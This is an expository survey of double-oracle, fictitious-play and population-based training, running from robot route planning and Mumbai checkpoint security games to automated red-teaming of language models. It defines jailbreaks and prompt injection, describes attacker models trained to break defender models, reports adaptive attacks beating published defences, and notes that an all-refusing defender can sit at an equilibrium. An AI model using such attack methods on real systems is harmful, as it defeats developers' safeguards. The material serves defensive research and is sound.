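# Double-oracle and population-based training of attackers and defenders, from security games to language-model red-teaming

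## Attack and defence as a game: terms and a small example

Double-oracle training and population-based training harden a defender by training it against a stored collection of attackers, whereas ordinary training uses one attacker at a time. A defender trained only against the newest attack may lose the ability to stop an older one, and may be unable to stop the next one. In double-oracle training, a game-theoretic calculation sets how much weight each stored attacker gets. Researchers have used such methods to plan the defence of computer networks and to train poker-playing programs, and they now apply them to language models.

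Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer forbids. A prompt injection is instructions hidden in text the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. Developers look for both by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system before outsiders do, and then train the model on the attacks that worked. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI automated this by training an attacker model against a range of defender models and then using its attacks to harden GPT-5.6. OpenAI did this because existing collections of attacks are limited in size. A model trained on such a collection soon overfits, meaning that it learns to resist those particular patterns but stays vulnerable to an opponent who adapts.

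Treating this contest as a game requires a payoff, usually the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its goal. These two ways of counting can give very different numbers. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as lost if at least one attack on it succeeds, so their rate rises with the number of tries. For example, an attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

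If the attacker wants the success rate as high as possible, the defender wants it as low as possible, and neither cares about anything else, then one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. It is a simplification. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, drop it for their simulated computer networks, because the two sides value the same outcome differently. (A break-in that costs a company a week of work may earn the intruder very little.)

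A pure strategy is one fixed option, which in this field is often a complete policy or model. Lanier and colleagues treat a complete policy, for instance a trained neural network that picks the defender's action in every situation, as a single pure strategy. Similarly, "a defence" can mean an entire language model together with its filters, and "an attack" can mean an entire attacking model. A table with one row per defence and one column per attack can therefore describe an exchange that unfolds over many turns. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over options. The player draws one option at random each time, and the opponent may know the probabilities but does not see the draw.

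### Three defences against three attacks

Take three defences, d1 to d3, and three attacks, a1 to a3, with invented success rates for a single attempt.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| d2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| d3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each defence nearly stops one attack, nearly always fails against another, and does middlingly against the remaining one. It is rock-paper-scissors with percentages.

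A best response is the option that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. Against d1 the attacker's best response is a3, and against a3 the defender's best response is d3. Suppose each side must commit to a single option. If the defender commits first and the attacker sees the choice, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time, whichever row the defender chose. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the row that holds that attack to 10%, which is 80 percentage points lower.

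Mixing removes that advantage. If the defender draws d1, d2 or d3 with equal probability for each request, attack a1 succeeds with probability (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, as do the other two attacks. The attacker can do no better than 50%, even knowing these probabilities. If the attacker mixes the three attacks equally, every defence lets through half on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 generalises this. If both sides may mix, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value, which is the payoff that the attacker can guarantee and the defender can hold the attacker to. In the table it is 0.5.

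The two equal mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy also has the best possible worst case against any opponent, which is the property that matters for security. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduces a software framework for learning in games, gives this property of equilibrium strategies as the reason researchers often regard equilibria as optimal in such games. Worst-case attack success is the success rate of the best attack against a given defence or mixture of defences. It is 0.9 for each defence alone and 0.5 for the equal mixture.

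Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from that ideal, as the amount a best-responding opponent gains over the value of the game. A defender who always plays d1 has an exploitability of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. One who tosses a coin between d1 and d2 faces success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so the exploitability is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. For the equal mixture it is zero. Papers often report one figure for a pair of strategies, but they do not all compute it the same way. For the pair d1 and a1, the defender would gain nothing by switching and the attacker could gain 0.8. Lanier and colleagues take the larger of the two gains, giving 0.8, while *OpenSpiel* takes their average, giving 0.4. Figures from different papers may therefore be on different scales.

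Anyone can find the best response in a table of nine numbers by eye, but nobody can do so for a language model, because the set of possible attacks has no practical limit. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the standard substitute, which is to hold one side fixed, train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), and record the opponent's reward. The trained opponent may do as well as the true best response or worse, so its reward is a lower bound on what the best response would achieve. A weak opponent therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

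### Training against the latest attack

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted classifiers that would still give the right label after an attacker had changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. They wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

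where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $S$ for the set of changes the attacker may make, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that hurts this network most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem: find parameters for which even that change does little harm.

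In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the program searches for damaging changes by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the current network's loss, then updates the network on the changed images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search took seven steps and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack the team tried. That was a large improvement for its time, but the team called the result "far from satisfactory". When the team trained with a one-step attack and allowed large changes, the network overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness against the multi-step one.

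The formula contains a single network, which is a pure strategy, and the procedure always attacks the current version of that network. Latest-opponent training extends this to whole attackers and defenders, training each side only against the newest version of the other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes the turn-by-turn form, iterated best response, as a mixture that puts all its weight on the newest opponent. Repeated red-teaming and patching of language models follows the same pattern. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop reactive because attackers exploit a frozen model, developers patch what the attackers found, and the defender stays one step behind.

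In the table, the loop never ends. If the defender starts with d1, the attacker trains against it and arrives at a3, which succeeds 90% of the time. The defender trains against a3 and arrives at d3, which cuts the rate to 10%. The attacker then moves to a2, the defender to d2, the attacker to a1, and the defender back to d1, where the cycle starts again. At every point, some attack succeeds against the current defence 90% of the time.

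A developer in this loop would see steady success, because each round of training cuts the current attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, and a test run right after the update confirms it. The developer would notice the regression only by also testing the new defence against attacks from earlier rounds. The remedy in the table uses only the existing defences. Keeping all three versions and drawing one at random for each request would have held every attack to a 50% success rate, whereas the newest version alone has a worst case of 90%.

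The table exaggerates the change at each turn by replacing one complete defence with another. Real training makes small adjustments to the parameters of one network, which may keep some of what it learned against a1 while it learns to stop a3. If it keeps enough, training produces a defence that is not in the table.

### A fourth defence

Suppose the defender also has d4, which lets every attack through 40% of the time. Against any single attack, d4 does worse than the right specialist, which lets that attack through only 10% of the time. But its worst case is 40%, compared with 50% for the equal mixture, so the defender should play d4 every time.

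Mixing d4 with the others does not help the defender. Suppose the defender plays d4 with probability $w$ and spreads the rest over d1, d2 and d3 in any proportions. The attacker can reply with an equal mixture of a1, a2 and a3, which succeeds half the time against each specialist and 40% of the time against d4. The overall success rate is $0.4w + 0.5(1-w)$, which is lowest at $w = 1$. The value of the enlarged game is therefore 0.4, and the defender attains it with the pure strategy d4.

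Latest-opponent training still does not find d4. Against a3 alone, the best response is d3, which lets through 10%, while d4 lets through 40%. Likewise, the matching specialist beats d4 against a1 and a2, so the sequence is the same as before. But against an equal mixture of the three attacks, each specialist lets through 50% and d4 lets through 40%, so d4 is the best response. It can therefore be right to train against a mixture of attacks even when it would be wrong to deploy a mixture of defences. People easily confuse the two uses because both are called mixing.

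How much this matters depends on whether a defence like d4 exists and whether training can reach it. At a flat 0.6 instead of 0.4, d4 would be useless and the defender would go back to mixing specialists. The image experiments give a little evidence that a generalist needs a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against the strong attack ended up giving every image the same label, and that the loss under attack fell as they enlarged the network. Those experiments tested classifiers against tiny changes to pixels. Today's language models are far larger, but they also face attacks far more varied than a shift of 8 in a colour value, so the result does not transfer in any simple way.

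### Three views of how to train

Researchers draw different lessons from this picture. Lanctot and colleagues favour training against a mixture of opponents, because policies that learn against only one overfit to it. They recommend keeping earlier opponents and training new policies against a weighted selection of them. Double-oracle methods take the weights from an equilibrium of the restricted game, which includes only the strategies found so far. Liu and colleagues favour training against the current opponent, with attacker and defender learning at the same time. One model plays both roles in their system, and they prove that at a Nash equilibrium its reply to every prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model that scores the game. *MAGIC* (2026) gives a similar result for a game in turns, where the defender sees the prompt before answering and must have a best reply to every possible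 prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, emphasise strong and varied attacks. They broke twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers reported rates near zero for most of the defences. The disagreement comes down to a few questions. Does training real models against the latest opponent produce cycles like those in the table, or does it drift towards something like d4? How useful is an equilibrium, given the proof in *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) that a defender who refuses every request is already at one if the game scores only malicious requests? How strong must the training attacker be before a low attack success rate is good evidence that a defence works, and how could anyone check? Can a company deploy a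 mixture of defenders when an attacker may retry until they draw one they can beat?

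## Training against a mixture: the double oracle algorithm

The double oracle algorithm can find an equilibrium without the full table of success rates if it has a way to solve small games and an oracle for each side. An oracle is a procedure that returns a best response to any mixture of the other side's strategies.

### A robot hiding from cameras

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) developed the algorithm in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* to plan routes for a robot that has a map of a building and must reach a goal there without being seen. An opponent has placed sensors, such as cameras, in the building. The robot cannot detect them, but its planner knows every place they could be and what area each would cover from there. Any spot that a sensor covers adds to the cost of a route through it, so the opponent in effect chooses a cost map. The planner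 wants the route cost low and the opponent wants it high, so the game is zero-sum, with the planner as the defender.

If the planner knew where the sensors were, it would face an ordinary shortest-path problem, which route-finding programs solve quickly. If it knew only the probability of each placement, it could average the cost maps and plan on the average just as quickly. The planner therefore already had a fast oracle. The direct alternative was to write the whole game as one linear program, minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. This took 8,713 seconds on a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements.

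The team's first algorithm adapted Jacques Benders's 1962 method for breaking up large linear programs. It used an oracle only for the robot and kept every possible sensor placement in memory. This works when there are few placements, but two sensors and 100 candidate locations give 4,950 pairs, each with its own cost map. The team therefore gave the opponent an oracle too, hence "double."

The equilibrium on their test map, a hall set up for robot laser tag, needed few strategies. The opponent could put a sensor in any of four locations, facing any of eight directions. In equilibrium, it uses just four of those 32 placements 99% of the time, and the robot picks its route at random from a mixture of paths. This solution is right only if the robot learns nothing on the way. If it could notice a sensor and turn back, the planning problem would be much harder.

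### The steps

Let $M(d,a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. Let $D$ and $A$ be the sets of all possible defences and attacks, and $D'$ and $A'$ the sets of those found so far. The algorithm starts with one arbitrarily chosen defence and one arbitrarily chosen attack, then repeats three steps.

1. Solve the restricted game among the stored strategies. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2016), in *A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*, write out the linear program for this. With $p_d$ as the probability of playing defence $d$, it is

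$$\min_{v,\,p}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{d \in D'} p_d\, M(d,a) \le v \;\text{ for every } a \in A', \qquad \sum_{d \in D'} p_d = 1, \quad p_d \ge 0.$$

The program minimizes $v$, while the constraints keep $v$ at or above the success rate of every stored attack against the mixture $p$. Solving the program also produces a weight for each constraint, and so for each stored attack. These weights are the attacker's equilibrium mixture $q$.

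2. Call both oracles. The attack oracle searches all of $A$, including attacks that nobody has stored, for the one that does best against $p$. Call its success rate $u$. The defence oracle searches all of $D$ for the defence that does best against $q$. Call the success rate that this defence allows $\ell$.

3. Add whatever the oracles returned to the stored sets. If both returned strategies that were already there, stop and output $p$ and $q$.

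Each added attack or defence requires new measurements, because the next linear program needs the success rate of every stored attack against every stored defence. Going from ten of each to eleven of each takes 21 new measurements. In the robot problem, the linear programs took little time to solve, and the route-finding oracle took at least 90% of the running time. The oracle's share is likely to be even larger if each oracle call trains a neural network, as in policy-space response oracles.

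Researchers who evolve populations of programs against each other had a similar idea. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, reports that these populations tended to lose traits that seemed useless at one point but became useful again later. In 2003 Ficici and Pollack proposed a "Nash memory", an archive that keeps the strategies in the equilibrium of the game discovered so far.

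### Why it ends at an equilibrium

Let $V$ be the value of the full game. The best attack against $p$ succeeds at rate $u$, so a defender who plays $p$ keeps the attack success rate at or below $u$, and $V \le u$. An attacker who plays $q$ always gets a success rate of at least $\ell$, so $V \ge \ell$. These bounds hold in every round, whatever the stored sets contain.

The bounds $u$ and $\ell$ make the algorithm useful before it finishes. The defender's exploitability is $u - V$ and the attacker's is $V - \ell$. The value of $V$ is unknown until the end, but the two exploitabilities sum to $u - \ell$, which can be computed from the oracles' results. A developer can therefore stop once this gap is small enough, as McMahan and colleagues did. Gilbert and Spanjaard needed only $\ell$. They were looking for a single fixed route under uncertain travel costs, and they used this bound to discard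 groups of routes that could not contain the best one.

The first part of the proof shows that the algorithm must stop. Each round either ends the algorithm or adds at least one new strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many. *CAP-DO* (2026), which describes a variant that differs only in its initial strategies, bounds the number of additions by the total number of strategies on both sides minus the number stored at the start.

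Second, the point where it stops is an equilibrium of the full game. Let $v$ be the value of the restricted game. If the attack oracle returns a stored attack, then $u \le v$, because the linear program holds every stored attack to at most $v$. If the defence oracle returns a stored defence, then $\ell \ge v$, because $q$ guarantees the attacker at least $v$ against every stored defence. Putting these together with the bounds gives

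$$v \le \ell \le V \le u \le v,$$

so all of them are equal. The mixture $p$ holds every possible attack to $V$, and $q$ achieves at least $V$ against every possible defence, so neither side can gain by changing alone.

The argument needs exact oracles. If the attack oracle misses the best attack, the algorithm may stop too early.

### A run on the three-by-three table

The algorithm starts with d1 and a1. Each row shows the equilibrium of the restricted game, the two bounds, and the strategy the oracles then add.

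| Round | Defender's mixture | Attacker's mixture | Lower bound $\ell$ | Worst-case attack success $u$ | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | a1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | a3 |
| 2 | d1 | a3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | d3 |
| 3 | 1/3 d1, 2/3 d3 | 2/3 a1, 1/3 a3 | 0.367 | 0.767 | a2 |
| 4 | 2/3 d1, 1/3 d3 | 2/3 a2, 1/3 a3 | 0.233 | 0.633 | d2 |
| 5 | equal thirds | equal thirds | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

The first two rounds are the same as in latest-opponent training. In round 3, latest-opponent training would switch to d3 alone. Double oracle still has a1 stored, so the linear program solves for a mixture that handles both a1 and a3. With one third of the weight on d1 and two thirds on d3, each attack succeeds 36.7% of the time. The attack oracle then finds a2, which succeeds 76.7% of the time against that mixture. The linear program then shifts weight towards d1, and the worst-case success rate falls to 63.3%.

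In round 3, the defence oracle adds nothing because no defence does better than d1 and d3 against the attacker's current mixture. The attack oracle still finds a large improvement, so one unsuccessful oracle call is not a reason to stop.

The lower bound falls from 0.367 to 0.233 in round 4 because the attacker's new mixture is easier to exploit than the previous one. Either side's exploitability can rise from one round to the next, and some later variants of the algorithm are designed to prevent this. Earlier bounds remain valid, so after round 4 the game's value must lie between 0.367, the best lower bound so far, and 0.633.

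This run needed four additions, the most that the limit in *CAP-DO* allows for a game with three strategies per side. It ended with the whole table stored, so the algorithm saved nothing. Savings come only in games where most strategies never enter the stored sets.

Putting back d4, the generalist defence that lets every attack through 40% of the time, does not change the first four rounds, because in each one some specialist lets through less than 40% of the attacker's mixture. In round 5 the attacker mixes all three attacks equally, and the defence oracle returns d4. In round 6 the linear program puts all the weight on d4, both bounds equal 0.4, and the algorithm stops.

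### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, an older method that George Brown proposed around 1950, also trains against a mixture but chooses the weights more simply. In every round, each side best-responds to the average of everything the other side has played so far, so an attack used in half of the past rounds gets half the weight. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games both sides' averages approach equilibrium.

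Fictitious play is simpler than double oracle. It stores each side's past choices with a count for each and makes one oracle call per side per round. Double oracle also has to fill in a table of stored attacks against stored defences and solve a linear program, but it can then set the weights to the equilibrium of the restricted game, which may give an old strategy zero weight. Fictitious play averages over all past choices, so it can only reduce an old strategy's weight by adding newer ones.

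Suppose that in the example fictitious play starts from d1 and a1, with both sides choosing simultaneously and ties going to the lower number. After five rounds, the defender's average strategy has a worst-case attack success of 0.74, while double oracle has reached 0.5. The average's worst case falls to 0.55 after eight rounds, rises to 0.645 by round 11, and is 0.62 after twenty rounds. If d4 is available, the defender in fictitious play picks it in round 6, the same round in which double oracle gives it all the weight. But d4 then has a weight of only one sixth in the average, and the weight on the old specialists shrinks slowly.

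For decades, it was an open question how long such fading can take. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after $t$ rounds the gap to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, so that a gap ten times smaller would take about a hundred times as many rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts how Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of this in 2014. In their game the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of strategies on each side, but the result relied on always breaking ties in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that convergence can be slower than Karlin conjectured even without ties. It constructed a game with ten strategies a side in which no ties occur after the first step and the gap shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$, so a gap ten times smaller can take a thousand times as many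 rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be as close to zero as one likes, again without ties. By contrast, double oracle finishes any game with ten strategies a side after at most 18 additions.

*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that in some games the average strategies approach the set of equilibria but never converge to a single one. This does not hurt the defender, because all of the defender's equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game have the same worst-case payoff.

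*Online Double Oracle* (2021) combines the two methods. It keeps the growing stored sets but replaces the linear program with an update that multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that increases with how well the strategy did in the last round. After $T$ rounds the remaining gap is of order $\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$, where $k$ is the size of the larger stored set at the end. The total number of possible strategies does not appear in this formula, which matters when that number is very large.

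The hybrid needs a rule for how much weight to give a newly found attack when it joins the others. *Online Double Oracle* resets all weights to equal values at each addition, which discards what was learned in earlier rounds. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. Computing this weight takes only one evaluation, because payoffs against a mixture are averages, and so a strategy's total payoff over all past rounds is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, they are played with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each 1/3. The paper's bound drops the logarithm, to order $\sqrt{k/T}$, provided that new strategies do not take too much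 of the weight when they are added. The paper measures this condition in experiments but does not prove that it always holds. The bound also covers only opponents in the stored sets, so it does not rule out a better attack that nobody has found.

### When it is fast

The support of a mixed strategy is the set of options it plays with positive probability. Double oracle tends to be fast when some equilibrium has a small support, because the oracles then need to find few strategies. In the robot problem, most of the enormous number of routes through a building go far out of the way or round in loops, and no oracle ever returns those. McMahan and colleagues solved seven versions of the problem, with grids of up to 269 by 226 cells and up to 328 sensor placements, in 14 to 47 rounds. Double oracle took 18.3 seconds on the version that took 8,713 seconds with linear programming. That comparison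 overstates the speedup, since the linear-programming software was running low on memory, but on the smallest grid, with 32 placements, double oracle still took only 1.9 seconds, compared with 56.8 for linear programming.

In their work on shortest paths under uncertain costs, Gilbert and Spanjaard also found that the stored sets stay small on some instances and become very large on others. They suspect that real problems usually have few solutions worth considering, which would keep the sets small.

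Double oracle can find an approximate equilibrium quickly even when the exact equilibrium has a large support. Suppose one player picks a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. At equilibrium the picker must use all $2^k$ strings equally, so the number of rounds double oracle needs to reach it exactly is exponential in $k$. But after $2t$ rounds neither player can gain more than $1/t$ by switching strategies, so after 200 rounds the possible gain is at most 0.01, however long the string is.

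A small support does not guarantee speed either. The run with d4 ended at an equilibrium in which the defender uses one defence, but only after the algorithm had stored all four defences and all three attacks. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen at any scale. For any rule that computes the training mixture from the restricted game alone, as double oracle does, any number of strategies $N$, and any odd support size up to $N$, there is a game with an equilibrium of that size that the rule either never reaches or reaches only after adding every strategy. A different rule would reach it within a couple of rounds more than the support size, but that rule needs payoffs from outside the restricted game, which a developer normally does not have. The restricted game contains no information about strategies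 that nobody has found yet, so a best response to its equilibrium may be useless for finding the equilibrium of the full game.

### A game that takes exponentially many rounds

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, give a more striking construction, because the game has a short description. Two players each pick a number from 0 to $n-1$ at the same time. If the numbers are equal, both score zero. Otherwise the player with the larger number wins one point from the other, or two if the numbers differ by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both pick the largest number, so each side's support is a single strategy.

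If double oracle starts with only the number 0 on both sides, the best response is 1, which wins two points, while every larger number wins only one. Both sides therefore add 1 to their strategies. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both sides play 1, and the best response to that is 2. The algorithm moves up one number per round and reaches the equilibrium only at the largest number.

With $n = 2^k$, the players can enter their numbers as $k$ binary digits, one per turn, without seeing each other's digits. To compute the score, it is enough to track whether the two numbers are equal so far, could still end up exactly one apart, or must end up further apart. The number of states therefore grows in proportion to $k$, while the number of rounds grows in proportion to $2^k$. With 20 digits, or about a million numbers, the algorithm needs about 350,000 rounds on average from a random start.

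The result holds with exact oracles, and the equilibrium and best responses are unique in every round, so neither better oracles nor better tie-breaking would help. Zhang and Sandholm also consider adding a best response only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount. That does not help either, because each new best response improves the payoff by a large amount.

Keeping old strategies does not help in this game. In every round the equilibrium puts all its weight on the largest number found so far, so double oracle behaves exactly like latest-opponent training. Fictitious play climbs at the same rate, since the next number up is also the best response to an equal mixture of all those below it. Starting from 0, the bounds are −2 and 2 in every round until the last, when both become 0. A developer who watched the gap for a hundred rounds would see no progress and could not tell whether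 the end was near.

The two-point prize for winning by exactly one makes the algorithm slow, because it rewards the smallest possible step. In terms of success rates, an attack tailored to the newest defence succeeds 100% of the time, while a far more advanced attack succeeds 75% of the time, so an attacker that maximises its success rate will always choose the tailored one. Without the prize, every larger number is an equally good response, and an oracle that picked among them at random would cover about half of the remaining distance each time and finish within a few dozen rounds. Zhang and Sandholm prove exponential time for that version only by assuming that the oracle always makes the least helpful choice. They need similar assumptions for games in which both players see the full state, and it remains open whether the algorithm can take exponential time there without them.

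Because of the theorem, nobody can guarantee in general that a modest number of rounds will be enough, even with perfect oracles and a tiny equilibrium. The theorem does not show that slow runs are typical. Zhang and Sandholm note that relatives of the algorithm reached strong play in large games such as StarCraft within tens or hundreds of rounds. This is limited evidence of fast convergence, because strong play against known opponents is compatible with high exploitability, and nobody can compute an exact best response in a game of that size. It is an empirical question whether attacks on language models form a long sequence in which each attack is best against the one just before it. It is at least plausible that a narrow attack against the latest patch does better than a general one, which is the property the construction exploits.

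In games where players move in turns, some variants need a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, even in the worst case. They achieve this by letting a player choose randomly among its stored policies at each decision, rather than only once at the start, so that a few policies can combine into very many.

### Continuous strategies

The proof that the algorithm stops assumes a finite number of strategies. An attacker who can change a pixel's brightness by any amount within a range has infinitely many, so the oracles could keep returning new ones forever. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) describes several ways to handle infinite strategy sets. Adam and colleagues showed in 2021 that the algorithm still reaches an approximate equilibrium in finitely many rounds if the strategy sets are closed and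 bounded, and Kroupa and Votroubek extended the result to more than two players in 2023. Both versions need an oracle that finds the best strategy in the whole space, which becomes very hard in high dimensions. Martin and Sandholm drop that requirement. They keep a fixed number of strategies for each side and improve the strategies and their weights together in small steps, so memory use does not grow.

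The algorithm may never reach an exact equilibrium in such games. In a game that Glicksberg and Gross analysed in 1953, each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the only equilibrium spreads its probability smoothly over the whole interval. A finite set of stored strategies can only approximate that equilibrium.

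## Training against a mixture: security games and network defence

Double oracle saves work only when most strategies never enter the stored sets, as in many security problems. A planner with a few guards and a large area to protect can arrange the guards in billions of ways, too many for one linear program, but few of those arrangements are worth considering. The planner also needs a mixture of arrangements, because an attacker who can predict a fixed schedule will go around it. Researchers call these problems security games. In a zero-sum security game, the planner's equilibrium mixture guarantees the same expected payoff even if the attacker learns the probabilities by watching the guards.

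### Checkpoints on the roads of Mumbai

After the attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police began setting up a limited number of inspection checkpoints around the city. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models the choice of locations as a zero-sum game on a road map. The attacker picks a path from an entry point, such as a landing spot on the coast, to one of several targets. The defender picks $k$ streets for checkpoints. If the path crosses a checkpoint, the police catch the attacker and both sides score zero. Otherwise the attacker gains the value of the target and the defender loses the same amount.

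In a network of 20 intersections with a street between every pair, a defender with five checkpoints can place them in about 2 billion ways, and the attacker can choose from about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ paths. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 intersections, a defender with four checkpoints has roughly $10^{10}$ placements and the attacker has at least $10^{12}$ paths, so a complete payoff table would need about $10^{22}$ entries.

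An earlier program, RANGER, avoided the long list of placements by choosing only how often to cover each street. It estimated the attacker's risk by adding up these probabilities along the path, which overstates the risk when one placement puts two checkpoints on the same path. Suppose three parallel streets lead from the entry point to a target worth 1, and a single street leads on from there to a target worth 2. The defender has two checkpoints. RANGER covers each parallel street 60% of the time and the last street 20% of the time, so it estimates that the defender catches 80% of attackers heading for the second target. But whenever one checkpoint is on the last street, the other is on a parallel street, and RANGER counts an attacker whose path crosses both as caught twice. The actual catch rate is at most 73%, which leaves the attacker an expected gain of at least 0.53. (The paper's worked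 example gives 0.8, which disagrees with its general formula.) The best mixture puts both checkpoints on parallel streets two thirds of the time and one on the last street otherwise, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 0.44. As the second target becomes more valuable, RANGER's result gets worse without limit relative to the best mixture. In tests on Mumbai road maps, RANGER missed the optimum in at least 90% of trials. Its average error was over 200, when the average target was worth 500.

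Jain and colleagues therefore kept whole placements and whole paths as the strategies and used double oracle. Let $T_a$ be the value of the target at the end of path $a$, and let $[d \cap a = \varnothing]$ equal 1 if placement $d$ has no checkpoint on path $a$, and 0 otherwise. The defence oracle solves

$$\min_{d}\; \sum_{a \in A'} q_a\, T_a\, [d \cap a = \varnothing]$$

and the attack oracle solves

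$$\max_{a}\; T_a \sum_{d \in D'} p_d\, [d \cap a = \varnothing].$$

Both problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the map. The defence oracle must choose $k$ streets that block as much of the stored attack as possible. This includes the set-cover problem, in which the task is to cover a collection of items with a limited number of sets. The attack oracle resembles the shortest-path problem of McMahan and colleagues' robot, but the robot's costs add up along its route. Here a second checkpoint from the same placement adds no risk, so the danger of one street depends on the rest of the path. Jain and colleagues proved the attack problem hard by turning a logical formula into a road map on which the attacker can find a path with only a 50% risk exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

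They still solved both problems, using standard optimisation software that handles yes-or-no choices, with one choice for each street. The running times below are in seconds on a desktop computer.

| Intersections | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 22.6 | 33.4 |
| 129 | 6.6 | 32.6 | 486 | 3,140 |
| 252 | 17.2 | 626 | 2,014 | 34,345 |

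The largest case took about nine and a half hours, probably almost all of it in the oracles, which needed far more time per round than the linear program. Stopping early saves time. On an artificial network with 50 intersections, the exact solution took 310 rounds, but the gap between the bounds had fallen to 1% of the largest possible payoff after about 210. Starting from sensible placements, such as checkpoints close to the targets, did not speed up the algorithm noticeably and sometimes slowed it down, because it had more strategies to handle. The model also assumes that a checkpoint always catches an attacker who passes it. Jain and colleagues said the method needed more work before the Mumbai police could use it.

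Later solvers handled road networks with tens of thousands of streets, although *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that they can take days or more when the inputs vary. Double oracle benefits when equilibria use few strategies, which seems fairly common. *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024) reports that equilibria in its practical applications use relatively few of the exponentially many paths. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) applies double oracle to a game in which a defence assigns each of $n$ defenders a part of the map to observe. The number of possible defences can approach $2^{n|V|}$, where $|V|$ is the number of locations, so three defenders on a map of 20 locations could have up to about $10^{18}$.

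*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) proves that, in zero-sum games where the attacker picks one target, the equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the defender's best response can. So if the defender's oracle cannot be solved in polynomial time, no other method can find the equilibrium in polynomial time either.

### Moves in sequence and hidden information

A checkpoint game has one move per side. A border patrol makes many, and its next move may depend on footprints it has just found. A complete strategy for such a game must specify an action for every situation that might arise. With ten possible situations and two options in each, that makes 1,024 complete strategies built from only 20 separate actions. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, therefore made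 the algorithm store sequences of a player's own actions instead of complete strategies. (An extensive-form game is one written as a tree of moves, and imperfect information means that players do not see everything that has happened.)

The rounds otherwise run as before, with the oracles searching the full game tree for best responses. The number of rounds cannot exceed the number of sequences in the game.

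When the algorithm stores fragments instead of complete strategies, play in the restricted game can reach a point where the player to move has no stored action. The algorithm scores such a point as if that player followed a fixed default rule from there on and the opponent replied as well as possible. This score is pessimistic for the player to move. An overoptimistic score could hide the opponent's chance to improve and make the algorithm stop at a wrong answer.

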